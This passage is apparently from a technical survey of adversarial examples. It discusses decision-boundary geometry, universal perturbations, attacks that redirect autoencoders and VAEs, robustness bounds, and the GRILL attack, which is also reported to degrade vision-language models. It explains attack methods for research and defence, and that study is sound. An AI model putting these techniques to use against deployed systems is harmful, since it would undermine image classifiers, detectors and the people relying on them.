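They also trained transformers without a narrow layer and increased the weight decay, a penalty on large weights. As the penalty grew, the number of directions needed to capture 95 percent of the variance in the activations fell from 29 to 6, and the correlation rose from 0.14 to 0.79. They suggest that ordinary regularisation may make networks vulnerable. In support vector machines, however, Tanay and Griffin had found that a heavier penalty weakened adversarial examples. Measuring robust accuracy at each level of weight decay would test the two views directly, but the transformer results cover only the pattern of the attacks.

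### Does robustness require less superposition?

In the toy model, adversarial training could reduce superposition by discarding features or by storing the same features differently. In *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?*, Elimadi (2026) repeated Gorton and Lewis's experiment at four sparsity levels between 0.78 and 0.90 and found that adversarially trained models discarded more features at every level.

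Elimadi then strengthened 30 of the 100 features by multiplying their values by 6, and made the other 70 faint by multiplying theirs by 0.2. The faint features represented the non-robust features of Ilyas and colleagues. Adversarial training removed exactly the 70 faint features at every sparsity level, while ordinary training kept all 100 features at the two highest sparsity levels. This suggests that the two views are linked because adversarial training removes fragile patterns and so leaves fewer features to pack.

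But the design makes that outcome very likely. Elimadi set the length of the attack at 10 percent of the average input length, which depends almost entirely on the strong features. At a sparsity of 0.90, the attack length is roughly 1, or five times the largest value a faint feature can take. An attack of that size overwhelms the faint features, while discarding them adds very little squared error. The experiment would be more informative if it included faint features that the attack could not overwhelm.

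Tests on image classifiers have produced a more complicated picture. Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025), in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, trained sparse autoencoders on networks for handwritten digits, clothing and CIFAR-10. They computed each dictionary direction's share p_i of the total activation and defined the effective number of features as

F = exp(−Σ p_i·log p_i)

F equals 50 if 50 directions are equally active, and less if a few of them dominate. Dividing F by the number of neurons gives a measure of superposition.

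Bereska and colleagues found that adversarial training can either raise or lower F. If robustness required less superposition, it should lower F in every case. In two-class tasks, it raised F to as much as twice its original value, while in ten-class tasks it lowered F by up to 60 percent. Networks with 8 hidden units lost features and those with 512 gained them. In a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, the early layers lost up to half of their effective features and the deep layers gained up to four times as many. They conclude that adversarial training adds features when a network has spare capacity and removes them when it doesn't.

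This may be compatible with the drop that Gorton and Lewis inferred, since ImageNet's thousand classes leave a ResNet18 much less spare capacity than CIFAR-10's ten. It is harder to reconcile with the idea that superposition is the main cause of fragility. In the toy model, adding features of length 1 to the same space always increases the average squared length of the rows, which increases the shift an attacker can produce before the ReLU. If the deep layers of a robust network do hold four times as many features, something else must make the network robust, perhaps early layers that pass on less of the perturbation.

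The counts are uncertain because they vary with the settings of the sparse autoencoder, and Bereska and colleagues recommend them only for comparing networks. F also doesn't measure how the features overlap, so it would miss the safer arrangements that Gorton and Lewis suspect.

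## How close decision boundaries lie and what shape they have

The four explanations give different reasons why a network's scores change so easily, but in their simplest forms they place its errors in the same region. In each, the score falls steadily along certain directions until the label changes, so the errors fill everything beyond a broad boundary that passes close to the image. Adversarial examples might instead form tiny pockets scattered among correctly classified images, or lie in sharp spikes that extend towards an image from another class's region.

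### Scattered pockets

Szegedy and colleagues suggested that adversarial examples lie in pockets so improbable that a test set almost never contains one of these examples, yet nearly every test image has one close to it, much as every real number has rational numbers arbitrarily close to it. Tanay and Griffin illustrate the analogy with a classifier that separates positive from negative numbers but gets every rational number wrong. It is almost certain to classify a randomly drawn real number correctly, but it makes errors arbitrarily close to that number. They then ask what could lead a network to learn such a strange rule.

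A network can't learn exactly that rule, because its scores change continuously. If it misclassifies an image by a clear margin, it also misclassifies every image within some distance of that one. Some of Szegedy and colleagues' own results also fit the idea poorly. When they made adversarial digits for one network, a smaller network misclassified 20.3 percent of them, although stronger random noise caused it no errors. If the pockets were accidents of training, two networks would rarely share them.

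The hypothesis was meant to explain why random sampling around an image so rarely finds an adversarial example. A flat boundary explains this just as well. Suppose an image with 3,072 values lies at distance r from a flat boundary, and the network misclassifies everything on the other side. Random noise of length 10r typically moves the image towards or away from the boundary by only

10r / √3,072 ≈ 0.18r

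The noise crosses the boundary less than once in 60 million tries, even though the errors fill half of the space.

### Random and worst-case directions

Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016), in *Robustness of classifiers*, worked out how much farther an attacker has to go without a free choice of direction. If n is the unit vector pointing straight at a flat boundary, the distance to the boundary along another unit vector v is

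r / |n·v|

For a random v in d dimensions, |n·v| is typically about 1/√d, which makes the distance about √d·r. An attacker who can pick the best direction within a random subspace of m dimensions needs to go only about

√(d/m)·r

An attacker limited to a hundredth of the dimensions needs a perturbation ten times as long as the shortest one possible with all of them, but the longer perturbation may still be hard to see.

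Fawzi and colleagues tested the formula on a small network for MNIST, another for CIFAR-10 and two larger ones for ImageNet, using 1,000 images for each. The subspaces had between a hundredth and a quarter as many dimensions as the input. The average distance to the boundary within them was between 1.00 and 1.10 times the predicted distance.

This is strong evidence that the errors do not lie in small pockets. A random subspace with 1 percent of the dimensions would miss nearly every such pocket, but the attacks found errors in these subspaces, at about the distance expected for a flat boundary. The boundary must therefore stay roughly flat out to about ten times its distance from the image.

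Fawzi and colleagues also prove a version of the formula for boundaries that curve very little. When the formula is applied to a hundredth of the dimensions, the radius of curvature has to be at least about 500 times r. They drew two-dimensional cross-sections of the boundaries instead of measuring this radius, which is hard to estimate in so many dimensions. In the cross-sections, the boundaries looked nearly straight except where two of them met.

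### Fifty directions at once

Random subspaces show what the boundary looks like in an average direction, whereas Paiton and colleagues searched for the directions in which it is closest. Their algorithm first looks for the shortest perturbation that changes an image's label. It then repeatedly looks for the next shortest, each perpendicular to all the previous ones, for up to 50 directions. If another class reached the image only through a narrow spike, the boundary would be near in one direction and far in the perpendicular ones.

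They ran the search on 100 CIFAR-10 test images, ten from each class, that the networks classified correctly. They compared a ResNet-50 with a larger WideResNet-70, each in an ordinary and an adversarially trained version. For the two ResNet-50 networks, the number of images with a boundary within a given distance was:

| Distance | Ordinary network, first direction | Ordinary network, tenth direction | Adversarially trained, first direction | Adversarially trained, tenth direction |
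|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 46 | 12 | 5 | 0 |
| 0.25 | 98 | 89 | 12 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 100 | 100 | 28 | 4 |
| 1 | 100 | 100 | 60 | 19 |
| 2 | 100 | 100 | 97 | 81 |

Perturbations became noticeable only beyond about the fiftieth direction for the ordinary network, but at about the twentieth for the adversarially trained one.

With ten classes, an image's label depends on nine gaps between logits. If the classifier were exactly linear, an exact search would find at most nine directions, because moving perpendicular to all nine would not change any gap. Finding 50 suggests that the boundary bends, but this is only rough evidence, since an inexact search may spread one slope over several directions.

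Paiton and colleagues conclude that adversarial examples are not isolated and do not come from sharp protrusions. A boundary that is near in 50 directions could still consist of 50 separate spikes, so they drew 100 random directions within each subspace, each a mixture of the perturbations already found, and searched along them for the boundary. The distance grew slowly and smoothly as they added dimensions, mostly over the first few. The boundary was only occasionally much farther away between the original perturbations than along them.

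However, these distances exclude every direction in which the boundary lay beyond the range of valid pixel values, which was up to 60 percent of directions for the ordinary network and up to 40 percent for the adversarially trained one. We would expect many such cases, because about half of all random mixtures point away from a roughly flat boundary. The measurements therefore support the view that a broad stretch of the boundary lies near the image, but not that the boundary surrounds it closely on all sides.

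The search is also greedy, like DeepFool, so its distances are upper bounds, which strengthens the case that the boundary is close. But if the search overestimates the first distance more than the later ones, the true distances grow faster from one direction to the next than the measured ones.

The evidence that decision boundaries lie close in many directions is weaker for handwritten digits. On MNIST, perturbations of length 2 reduced the ordinary network's accuracy to 1.8 percent along the first direction, but only to 47.9 percent along the third and 93.6 percent along the tenth. For more than 95 percent of the digits, the search found fewer than 30 directions. Paiton and colleagues describe the MNIST results as largely consistent with those for CIFAR-10, and suggest that the search struggled because most digit pixels are already close to the limits of the permitted range. Even so, the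 claim rests mainly on CIFAR-10, a single set of small photographs.

### Which way the boundary bends

The curvature of a boundary in a given direction is one over the radius of the circle that fits it best there, so a flat boundary has zero curvature. For images with 3,072 values, the boundary has 3,071 principal curvatures at each point, one for each of a set of perpendicular directions along it. In Paiton and colleagues' convention, positive curvature means the boundary wraps around the image, like a bowl around a marble, and negative curvature means it bends away from the image.

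The sign matters to an attacker who moves sideways instead of straight at the boundary. Suppose the nearest point of the boundary is at distance 1. If the boundary wraps around the image with a radius of 100, a sideways step of

√(100² − 99²) ≈ 14

reaches it. If the boundary is flat or bends away, a sideways step never does.

Paiton and colleagues measured the decision boundary's curvature for 50 of the images, in up to ten directions each. They replaced the networks' ReLU units with smooth ones, because the boundary of a ReLU network consists of flat pieces joined at sharp edges. Every boundary point had both positive and negative curvatures, but in ordinary networks the average near images tended to be negative. The boundary bent more in the directions the search had found than in random ones. This is consistent with the nearly straight cross-sections that Fawzi and colleagues drew, because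 each of those included a random direction.

They derived a new curvature formula because earlier ones failed on a simple test. On a ten-dimensional sphere of radius 1, where every curvature should be 1, a formula from a 2019 thesis by Moosavi-Dezfooli was off by 150 on average, and another earlier formula was off by 0.1. One extra zero among ten otherwise correct values would produce that 0.1 error, so the second formula may be less wrong than the comparison suggests.

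Adversarial training moved the boundary farther from the images and flattened it, most of all near them. The curvature results for the larger architecture were similar, but they come from only ten images. Flattening alone can't explain the added robustness, because a linear classifier has a perfectly flat boundary and can still be very fragile, as Goodfellow and colleagues' classifier for 3s and 7s was. The boundary also had to move farther away, and the experiment does not show whether flattening helped move it.

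Adversarial training also changed which classes lay nearby. Across the 50 directions, it made the mix of wrong labels more even for eight of the ten classes in the ResNet-50 and six of the ten in the larger network. Paiton and colleagues conclude that the nearby classes became less related in meaning to the original class. This is a little surprising if adversarial training makes a network rely on visible features, because we would then expect the nearest wrong classes to look like the original class.

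### One perturbation for many images

The boundaries near different images also share directions. Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2016), in *Universal adversarial perturbations*, looked for a single perturbation that would change the labels of most photographs. Their algorithm goes through training images one at a time. Whenever the current perturbation fails to change an image's label, the algorithm adds the smallest extra change that does, then scales the total back if it exceeds the permitted size.

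"Universal adversarial perturbations" computed a single perturbation for each of six networks from 10,000 ImageNet photographs and tested it on 50,000 others. Changing each pixel value by at most 10 brightness steps out of 255, the perturbation changed the labels of between 78 and 94 percent of the test photographs, depending on the network. For GoogLeNet, a perturbation computed from only 500 photographs, fewer than one per class, still changed more than 30 percent of the labels.

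Universal perturbations have to be longer than those made for a single image. When limited by Euclidean length, they were about 4 percent as long as an average image, compared with about 0.2 percent for DeepFool's perturbations of GoogLeNet. By the √d rule, a perturbation in a random direction would need to be 388 × 0.2 ≈ 78 percent as long as the image. A universal perturbation is therefore about twenty times as long as a tailored one and about a twentieth as long as random noise with the same effect.

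These results are hard to reconcile with the idea that adversarial examples lie in isolated pockets, because one fixed perturbation would have to move each of some 40,000 photographs into a separate pocket nearby. A network can also have several such universal perturbations, and five computed for GoogLeNet were almost perpendicular to one another. Some also work across architectures. The one computed for VGG-19 changed at least 53 percent of the labels assigned by each of the other five networks.

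Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2017), in *Analysis of universal adversarial perturbations*, attribute the effect to curvature. They prove that small universal perturbations exist if the boundaries near most images wrap around them along the same m directions. If every image is at distance 1 from its boundary and the curvature in those directions is at least κ, a perturbation of length about

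1/(κ·√m) + 1/√κ

is enough. The reason is the sideways step described above, which works without pointing at the nearest boundary, so the same step can serve images whose nearest boundaries lie in different directions. They report that deep networks do have such shared directions, and that random vectors drawn from them work well as universal perturbations.

This is compatible with the negative average curvature that Paiton and colleagues found. They chose directions separately for each image, while the 2017 analysis concerned directions shared by many images. A boundary can also bend away from an image in most directions and still wrap around it in a few.

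Flat boundaries might also be enough to explain universal perturbations. The 2017 analysis includes a theorem for flat boundaries but rejects them as a full explanation because, for deep networks, the theorem guarantees success only with large perturbations. However, the theorem gives a loose upper limit on the size needed, so smaller perturbations may also work. For a linear classifier with 1,000 classes, it guarantees that either a perturbation about 260 times as long as the distance to the boundary or its reverse will change 80 percent of the labels. The universal perturbations found in practice were only about twenty times as long as those tailored to individual images. They also pushed most images towards a few dominant labels, which would happen in a linear classifier too if the perturbation raised one class's logit above all the others.

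Training on universal perturbations helped only a little. Further training one network on a mixture of clean images and images with one of ten universal perturbations added reduced the share of labels that a new universal perturbation changed from 93.7 percent to 76.2 percent. We would expect this if the boundary is close in many directions, because training against a few of them leaves many others unprotected.

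### How much boundary there is

A network might also be fragile because its boundary is long and convoluted, with many folds near the data. Burfitt, Brodzki and Dłotko (2026), in *Understanding the Geometry of Deep Learning with Decision Boundary Volume*, measured the size of the boundary, which corresponds to the length of a curve in the plane or the area of a surface in space. They used a formula for the volume of the thin layer of points within ε of a surface of size V, which for small ε is approximately

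2ε·V

To estimate the volume of the layer, they sampled 100,000 random points and counted those whose label a one-step attack of size ε could change. They did this around training images and around boundary points between images of different classes.

They applied the method to small networks that classify images of digits, clothing or CIFAR-10 objects, trained with different amounts of dropout, which randomly switches off units during training. In convolutional networks, the amount of boundary around the training images was smallest at or slightly below the dropout rate with the best test accuracy, while the amount between the classes generally grew with dropout. In fully connected networks, the pattern differed between datasets and even between training algorithms.

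This links the size of the boundary to ordinary accuracy, but Burfitt and colleagues did not measure robust accuracy. Size is also a poor guide to distance, so a network can become fragile without its boundary growing. In the earlier example of a tilted boundary, raising k moves the boundary closer to the class means, but its length inside any circle centred on the origin stays the same.

### Which explanations fit a broad front

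The √d gap between random and worst-case directions supports the high-dimension view, since Goodfellow and colleagues' sum produces the same gap between random and chosen signs. But the gap appears with any nearly flat boundary, regardless of why the boundary is close to the image. High dimension therefore explains why noise is so much weaker than an attack, but leaves open why the attack can be so small.

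If training does not fully determine the boundary, the boundary should be close in many directions, because photographs barely vary in thousands of directions. Universal perturbations are also consistent with this view, since the perturbation that Melamed and colleagues constructed lies along the same line for every input. Paiton and colleagues did not test whether their 50 directions lead off the data manifold, which would have been a more specific check.

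If a network uses enough fragile patterns or overlapping features, they would also produce many directions in which a decision boundary is close, but neither explanation predicts how many. Both can also explain why perturbations transfer between networks.

Repeating the mislabelled-image experiment of Ilyas and colleagues with perturbations along, say, the fortieth direction could help to decide between these views. A new network trained on those images should learn something about clean photographs if that direction carries a real pattern, but nothing useful if the direction is only left over from the first network's random starting weights.

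## Whether a small change can redirect an autoencoder

An attacker redirects an autoencoder by making it return a chosen image instead of the one it was given. Tabacof and colleagues attempted this through the latent code.

### Matching another image's code

Their attack starts with a source image x, a target image and a trained autoencoder whose weights stay fixed. The attacker encodes the target to get its latent code z_t, then searches for a change d to the source that minimises

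Δ(z_a, z_t) + C·‖d‖

where z_a is the code of x + d and Δ measures how far apart the two codes are. Every pixel of x + d has to stay within the valid range. The decoder receives only the code, so if the codes match, it returns the target's reconstruction. The constant C sets the price of changing the input.

For a plain autoencoder, Δ is the Euclidean distance between the codes. A VAE's code is a normal distribution, so Tabacof and colleagues used the KL divergence. For one coordinate with means μ_a and μ_t and the same standard deviation σ, this is

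(μ_a − μ_t)² / (2σ²)

It measures the gap between the means relative to the encoder's noise. A gap of 0.5 gives a value of 12.5 if σ is 0.1, but 0.125 if σ is 1.

They attacked autoencoders for MNIST, with codes of 20 numbers, and for SVHN, a set of colour photographs of house numbers, with codes of 100. There was no clear threshold for success, so they ran the attack on 25 random pairs of images, using 100 values of C for each pair, and plotted how close each reconstruction came to the target against how much the input had changed.

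Changes as small as those that fool classifiers barely affected the reconstructions, and producing a close copy of the target required heavy distortion. Between these extremes, the reconstruction's similarity to the target increased in proportion to the distortion. It stopped increasing once the altered image's code matched the target's, well before the distortion was as large as the difference between the original and target images. VAEs were slightly harder to attack than plain autoencoders, and attacks were much harder on MNIST than on SVHN. Tabacof and colleagues concluded that autoencoders are much more robust than classifiers.

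### How much of the difference is scoring

As in the earlier cat example, a classifier's label can flip while its logits change steadily. The table compares such an attack with one on an autoencoder, in which the reconstruction moves towards the attacker's target in equal steps.

| Logit gap | Probability of the original class | Label | Reconstruction's progress towards the target |
|---|---|---|---|
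| 4 | 0.98 | original | 0 percent |
| 2 | 0.88 | original | 25 percent |
| 0 | 0.50 | tie | 50 percent |
| −2 | 0.12 | target | 75 percent |
| −4 | 0.02 | target | 100 percent |

Tabacof and colleagues suggest that converting logits to probabilities helps the attacker. But the conversion can't change the label, because the class with the highest logit also has the highest probability. It explains why the classifier's failure looks abrupt, but not why so little distortion is enough to cause it.

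The scoring does affect when an attack counts as finished. An attack on a classifier succeeds just past the middle row, while a full redirection has to reach the last row. If both outputs move steadily, redirection looks twice as hard as it would if we counted the attack as successful once the reconstruction was closer to the target than to the source.

Measurements by Kos and colleagues allow a rough comparison. Their attack on latent codes changed MNIST digits by a root-mean-square average of 0.105 per pixel, and halving this to adjust for the difference in scoring gives about 0.05. Szegedy and colleagues needed changes of 0.058 and 0.065 to make two ordinary digit classifiers wrong on every image. The difference in scoring could therefore account for the whole gap on handwritten digits.

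A small change can't redirect an autoencoder for colour photographs. On SVHN, Kos and colleagues' attack on latent codes made changes with an average length of 2.80, or 1.40 after halving. For an ordinary classifier of CIFAR-10 photographs, which have the same number of pixels, Paiton and colleagues found a boundary within 0.25 of 98 out of 100 images. Even the halved SVHN average is more than five times that distance. However, the datasets differ, and Kos and colleagues did not search for the smallest change that would work, so the true gap may be smaller.

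### Three attacks on digits, house numbers and faces

Kos and colleagues considered a practical threat to two people who share an autoencoder and send each other only the codes of their pictures to save bandwidth. An attacker gives the sender an altered photograph of a kitten, and the receiver's decoder turns the photograph's code into a request for money.

They mostly attacked a VAE-GAN, a VAE whose decoder is trained alongside a second network, which is trained to distinguish the decoder's reconstructions from real images. One of their attacks matched the target's latent code, much as Tabacof and colleagues had done. Another used the VAE's training loss to bring the output close to the target's reconstruction. For the third, they trained a classifier on the latent codes and attacked that classifier.

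The attack on the classifier was the least effective. On MNIST it made the classifier choose the target digit almost every time, but many of the reconstructions did not show that digit. When the target was a 4, most reconstructions looked like a 5. Kos and colleagues infer that the classifier is easier to fool than the generative model. The attack was designed to fool the classifier, so the comparison favours the generative model, but it does show that a code can fool the classifier without producing a picture of the target digit.

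To score thousands of attacks automatically, the researchers encoded each reconstruction again and classified the new code. This score can be misleading. When they used one particular 8 as the target for the latent attack, none of the results counted as an 8, yet every digit from 1 to 7 and every 9 changed its label. Only the 0s kept theirs. The autoencoder probably reconstructed that 8 as something the classifier labeled a 0, in which case the attack worked every time but scored zero.

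On SVHN, Kos and colleagues judged about 85 of 100 reconstructions from the latent attack to be convincing zeros, compared with about 5 from the attack on the output. Of 12 altered inputs examined more closely, two looked like zeros themselves and two were ambiguous. By the standard set out at the start, an autoencoder that returns a zero for such an input has not been fooled.

On CelebA, a set of photographs of celebrities' faces, the attack on the output produced closer copies of the target face than the latent attack did, with slightly smaller changes (an average length of 8.98 compared with 9.78). Kos and colleagues therefore dispute the earlier finding that attacking the output only blurs it. But the changes were not small, since a length of 8.98 over 12,288 pixel values is 0.081 per value, or about 21 of the 255 brightness steps if the values run from 0 to 1.

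### What a perfect copier would score

Gondim-Ribeiro, Tabacof and Valle (2018), in *Adversarial Attacks on Variational Autoencoders*, summarized the trade-off between distortion and success in one number. They plotted the reconstruction's distance from the target against the size of the input change. The distance runs from 1 before the attack to 0 for the best possible copy, and an input change of size 1 equals the distance between source and target. The score is the area under this curve times 100, so a higher score means more resistance to attack.

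For comparison, an autoencoder that copied its input perfectly would score 50, because its output would move exactly as far as its input and the curve would be a straight line from 1 down to 0. If the curve is straight but the autoencoder amplifies changes, so that the attack reaches the target at a distance h, the score is 50h. A score of 25 then means the attacker has to change the source by half the difference between the two images.

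They tested a VAE with fully connected layers, a convolutional VAE and DRAW. DRAW is a recurrent VAE that builds its reconstruction over several steps, and it can use attention to restrict each step to a small window of the image. The table gives average scores over MNIST, SVHN and CelebA.

| Model | Attack on the latent code | Attack on the output |
|---|---|---|
| Fully connected VAE | 25 | 27 |
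| Convolutional VAE | 27 | 33 |
| DRAW, 1 step, no attention | 19 | 27 |
| DRAW, 1 step, attention | 33 | 37 |
| DRAW, 16 steps, no attention | 75 | 26 |
| DRAW, 16 steps, attention | 95 | 47 |

The ordinary VAEs amplified the attacker's changes about twofold, so they are fragile, but only mildly. In the two-dimensional example of an autoencoder with an untrained direction, the amplification was tenfold: a change of 0.2 moved the output by 2.

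The scores of 75 and 95 are unreliable measures of resistance, because an attacker can always blend the target into the source, and simple blending should score about 50 against any autoencoder that copies well. A score of 95 means the optimised attack did far worse than blending. When Gondim-Ribeiro and colleagues attacked the output instead, 16-step DRAW without attention was no more resistant than a plain VAE.

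They conclude that both the repeated steps and the attention make DRAW more resistant. Under the more successful of the two attacks on each model, going from 1 step to 16 raises the score from 19 to 26 without attention and from 33 to 47 with it. Both still help, but much less than they do against the attack on the latent code. Even the best score is close to that of a model that copied its input perfectly.

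Gondim-Ribeiro and colleagues also used two sizes of latent code, but their main results average over both. Those results therefore do not test the prediction from superposition that shorter codes make an autoencoder more fragile.

In 2018, no attack they tried could produce a convincing copy of the target without visibly changing the source.

### Nearly invisible changes to a deeper model

Results from larger models weakened that finding. In *Diagnosing Vulnerability of Variational Auto-Encoders to Adversarial Attacks*, Kuzina, Welling and Tomczak (2021) attacked NVAE, a deep VAE with many layers of latent codes, trained on CelebA. The upper layers determine the broad features of a face and the lower ones its details. The attack matched the codes in only some of the upper layers to the target's. Kuzina and colleagues measured similarity with an index designed to follow human perception,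 where 1 means identical.

| Upper layers matched | Altered and original input | Reconstructions of altered and original input | Reconstructions of altered input and target |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.99 | 0.25 | 0.51 |
| 2 | 0.97 | 0.25 | 0.65 |
| 4 | 0.98 | 0.30 | 0.55 |
| 8 | 0.99 | 0.46 | 0.42 |

The inputs hardly changed, yet in three of the four settings the reconstruction was closer to the target's reconstruction than to the original's. It took on the target's hairstyle, smile and facing direction. A similarity of 0.65 is far from a copy, and the experiment used only 45 altered images, but the result contradicts the idea that small changes barely affect reconstructions.

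Kuzina and colleagues also scored the altered images with a modified likelihood bound that another group had proposed for detecting anomalies. The altered images always looked more anomalous than real ones. A check on the likelihood p(x) might therefore catch this attack, although the attack was not designed to evade one.

Many attackers do not need a chosen target. For example, some detectors of AI-generated images assume that an autoencoder reconstructs generated images more accurately than real ones. In *Training-Free Reconstruction-Based AI-Generated Image Detectors Are Inherently Vulnerable to Adversarial Examples*, Demchenko, Ricker and Fischer (2026) increased the reconstruction error with imperceptible changes, so that the detectors classified generated images as real. Changes made to fool one detector also fooled others. In image compression, attackers may try to degrade the picture,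 increase the file size, or both (*End-to-End Learned Image Coding*, 2026).

### What makes a VAE robust

In *Towards a Theoretical Understanding of the Robustness of Variational Autoencoders*, Camuto, Willetts and colleagues (2020) set out conditions under which a VAE is robust to small changes in its input. Because reconstructions change continuously and a VAE's encoder is random, the paper defines robustness with a tolerance and a probability. A VAE is r-robust to a perturbation if the perturbed input's reconstruction is more likely than not to be within distance r of the reconstruction from the original input's average code.

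Their main theorem gives a lower bound on the size of change that an input can withstand. Up to terms that vanish for small changes, it is

σ_min · Φ⁻¹(p) / ‖J‖

Here σ_min is the smallest standard deviation of the encoder's noise in any coordinate of the code, and p is the probability that this noise alone leaves the reconstruction within r. J is the matrix of derivatives of the average code with respect to the pixels, and ‖J‖ is the square root of the sum of its squared entries.

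The worst case in the proof is a decoder that fails for every code beyond a flat boundary. Without an attack, the noise crosses the boundary with probability 1 − p, so the boundary is Φ⁻¹(p) standard deviations from the average code. To make failure more likely than not, the attacker must move the average code past the boundary. A change of length ℓ to the input moves the average code by at most about ‖J‖·ℓ, which gives the bound.

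With σ_min = 0.1, p = 0.99 and ‖J‖ = 1, the bound is 0.23. The encoder in the earlier two-dimensional example, z = x1 + 10·x2, has ‖J‖ ≈ 10, which reduces the bound to 0.023. The formula resembles the first-order distance for a classifier, which is also a margin divided by a slope. Training a VAE on clean images does not limit the slope in directions where the images do not vary, so the theorem's guarantee is weakest where the boundary view predicts fragility.

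More noise in the encoder seems to help, since σ_min is in the numerator, but it also scatters the reconstructions, which lowers p and eventually cancels the gain. Camuto and colleagues tested VAEs trained to give each coordinate of the code a separate meaning, such as hair colour. One of these is the β-VAE, which multiplies the KL term in the training loss by a factor β. They found that this training tends to increase the encoder's noise and reduce its slope, and that the resulting models withstand larger changes.

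Kuzina and colleagues got less encouraging results on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small pictures of clothing. Raising β reduced how far an attack moved the code, but the reconstructions were still closer to the target than to the source. One possible reason is that a larger β brings the codes of all images closer together, so a smaller move can reach another image's code. Raising β also made the model worse. At β = 10, the average negative log-likelihood had risen from 233.9 to 250.6.

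Making the encoder more stable may also make the decoder less stable. If an encoder responds less to each change in the image, the decoder has to respond more to each change in the code, or the reconstructions lose contrast. In *On the Adversarial Robustness of Generative Autoencoders in the Latent Space*, Lu and Chen (2023) attacked decoders directly by altering the code, as someone might do while it is in transit. Consistent with this reasoning, raising β from 1 to 50 in a relative of the β-VAE lowered their robustness score by 4 to 19 percent, depending on how they measured image quality.

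They also found plain autoencoders more robust than VAEs to changes in the code, by 11 to 14 percent on MNIST but by less than 2 percent on CelebA. Attacks on the code need careful interpretation, however, because the changes can be large relative to the code. With codes of ten numbers, a change of length 1 could turn a digit almost black. If each number has a standard deviation of 1, a typical code has length √10 ≈ 3.2, so this change is nearly a third as long as the code. A decoder ought to produce a different picture when its code changes that much, but an almost black image is still a failure because it is not a digit.

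### Rounding the code

Another possible defence is to replace the code with the nearest entry in a fixed list, so that small shifts disappear. *Vector Quantized Information Bottleneck Mitigation of Adversarial Attacks on Modulation Classifiers* (2026) tested this on radio signals, which an autoencoder reconstructed before a classifier identified them. The classifier remained more than 95 percent accurate under small and medium attacks when the autoencoder replaced its codes this way, but with an ordinary VAE its accuracy fell to 84 percent under a one-step attack and 54 percent under a many-step one.

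Rounding has a zero gradient almost everywhere, so it can defeat a gradient-based attack without making the model robust. Only an adaptive attack could show how much of the advantage comes from robustness. Madden, Dorje and Li (2025), in *Bitstream Collisions in Neural Image Compression via Adversarial Perturbations*, give a reason to doubt the advantage. They perturbed images with different content until a neural compression system produced exactly the same compressed file for each, so no decoder could tell them apart. If an attacker can make the codes nearly match before rounding, rounding can make them identical.

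### Restoring the attacker's gradient

Gradient masking might also have affected attacks on autoencoders that don't round their codes. Krishnamurthy Ramanaik, Roy and colleagues (2025) argue in *Revealing Hidden Vulnerabilities in Autoencoders through Gradient Signal Restoration* that standard attacks miss much of the possible damage because the gradients they rely on shrink as they pass back through the network.

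Each layer's weight matrix stretches some directions of its input and shrinks others, by factors called singular values. A layer is badly conditioned if the largest factor is many times the smallest. An attacker computes an attack by passing the gradient backwards through the layers, and each layer scales it by the same factors. If three layers in a row each shrink a component of the gradient to a hundredth of its size, only a millionth of it reaches the pixels. Autoencoders are prone to bad conditioning because they discard directions to compress an image, and training can make the imbalance worse.

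The proposed remedy, GRILL, adds signals from the layers in between. Let δ_k be the distance between the outputs of layer k for the clean and the altered image, and δ* the distance between the final outputs. An ordinary attack maximises either δ* or the distance between the latent codes. GRILL maximises

δ* · (δ_1 + δ_2 + … + δ_{n−1})

where n is the number of layers. By the product rule, the gradient is

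(δ_1 + … + δ_{n−1})·∇δ* + δ*·(∇δ_1 + … + ∇δ_{n−1})

Suppose there is only one intermediate layer, with δ_1 = 3 and δ* = 2. If ∇δ* has shrunk to length 0.001 while ∇δ_1 has length 1, the first term has length 0.003 and the second has length 2, so the attacker still has a gradient to follow.

Krishnamurthy Ramanaik and colleagues tested GRILL on five autoencoders, mostly with universal perturbations. These attacks aimed to cause any damage, rather than to produce a chosen target like the earlier attacks on digits and faces. They measured damage as the Euclidean distance between the reconstructions before and after the attack, across 2,000 images.

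They repeated the tests with a defence that uses Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, a random sampling method, to move each code towards more probable ones before decoding. Both GRILL and the strongest standard attack were adaptive in these tests. The table shows how much more damage GRILL did than the standard attack.

| Autoencoder | Conditioning | Extra damage without the defence | Extra damage with the defence |
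|---|---|---|---|
| NVAE | Bad in many layers | 38 to 57 percent | up to 102 percent |
| DiffAE, with a diffusion model as decoder | Bad in the encoder's last layer | 14 to 16 percent | up to 15 percent |
| TC-VAE, a relative of the β-VAE | Fairly good | up to 13 percent | up to 35 percent |
| β-VAE | Fairly good | about the same | up to 78 percent |
| Masked autoencoder | Fairly good | about the same | none |

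Without the defence, GRILL's extra damage over standard attacks was greatest for the badly conditioned models, as the theory predicts. But with the defence, it was greater for the β-VAE and TC-VAE than for DiffAE. Krishnamurthy Ramanaik and colleagues say this is because the defence suppresses standard attacks more than it suppresses GRILL. Using more of the intermediate layers made the attack on NVAE stronger, and each step took no more computation than in a standard attack on the latent code. GRILL also degraded the answers of Gemma 3 and Qwen 2.5, two models that describe images in words, more than standard attacks did.

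The permitted changes were large for DiffAE, at 0.21 to 0.30 per pixel value, compared with 0.025 to 0.05 for NVAE. A change of 0.21 is about 54 of the 255 brightness steps if pixel values run from 0 to 1, or about 27 if they run from −1 to 1.

### Whether the gradients had really vanished

The extra damage shows that standard attacks were too weak, but the evidence that vanishing gradients made them weak is less convincing.

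A layer that shrinks a gradient on the way back also shrinks the corresponding change on the way forward, so in a linear autoencoder a tiny gradient correctly indicates that a change has almost no effect. A tiny gradient misleads an attacker only if the network responds weakly near the clean image and more strongly farther away. That is plausible for a deep network, but the singular values of the weight matrices do not show that it happens.

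Gradient size also matters less than it seems, because all the attacks used Adam, an optimiser that rescales each pixel's step by the recent size of its gradient. A uniformly small gradient therefore barely slows them down. Krishnamurthy Ramanaik and colleagues show that GRILL's gradients are much larger than those of standard attacks, but we would expect that anyway, because its objective multiplies one distance by the sum of many others.

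Their own comparison with a simpler attack counts against the explanation. The simpler attack drops δ* and maximises only the sum of the intermediate distances. If ∇δ* had vanished, GRILL's gradient would point in the same direction as the simpler attack's and differ only in length, a difference that Adam largely cancels out. The two attacks should then do similar damage. But GRILL did much more damage to both NVAE and DiffAE, so the gradient of δ* was probably still contributing.

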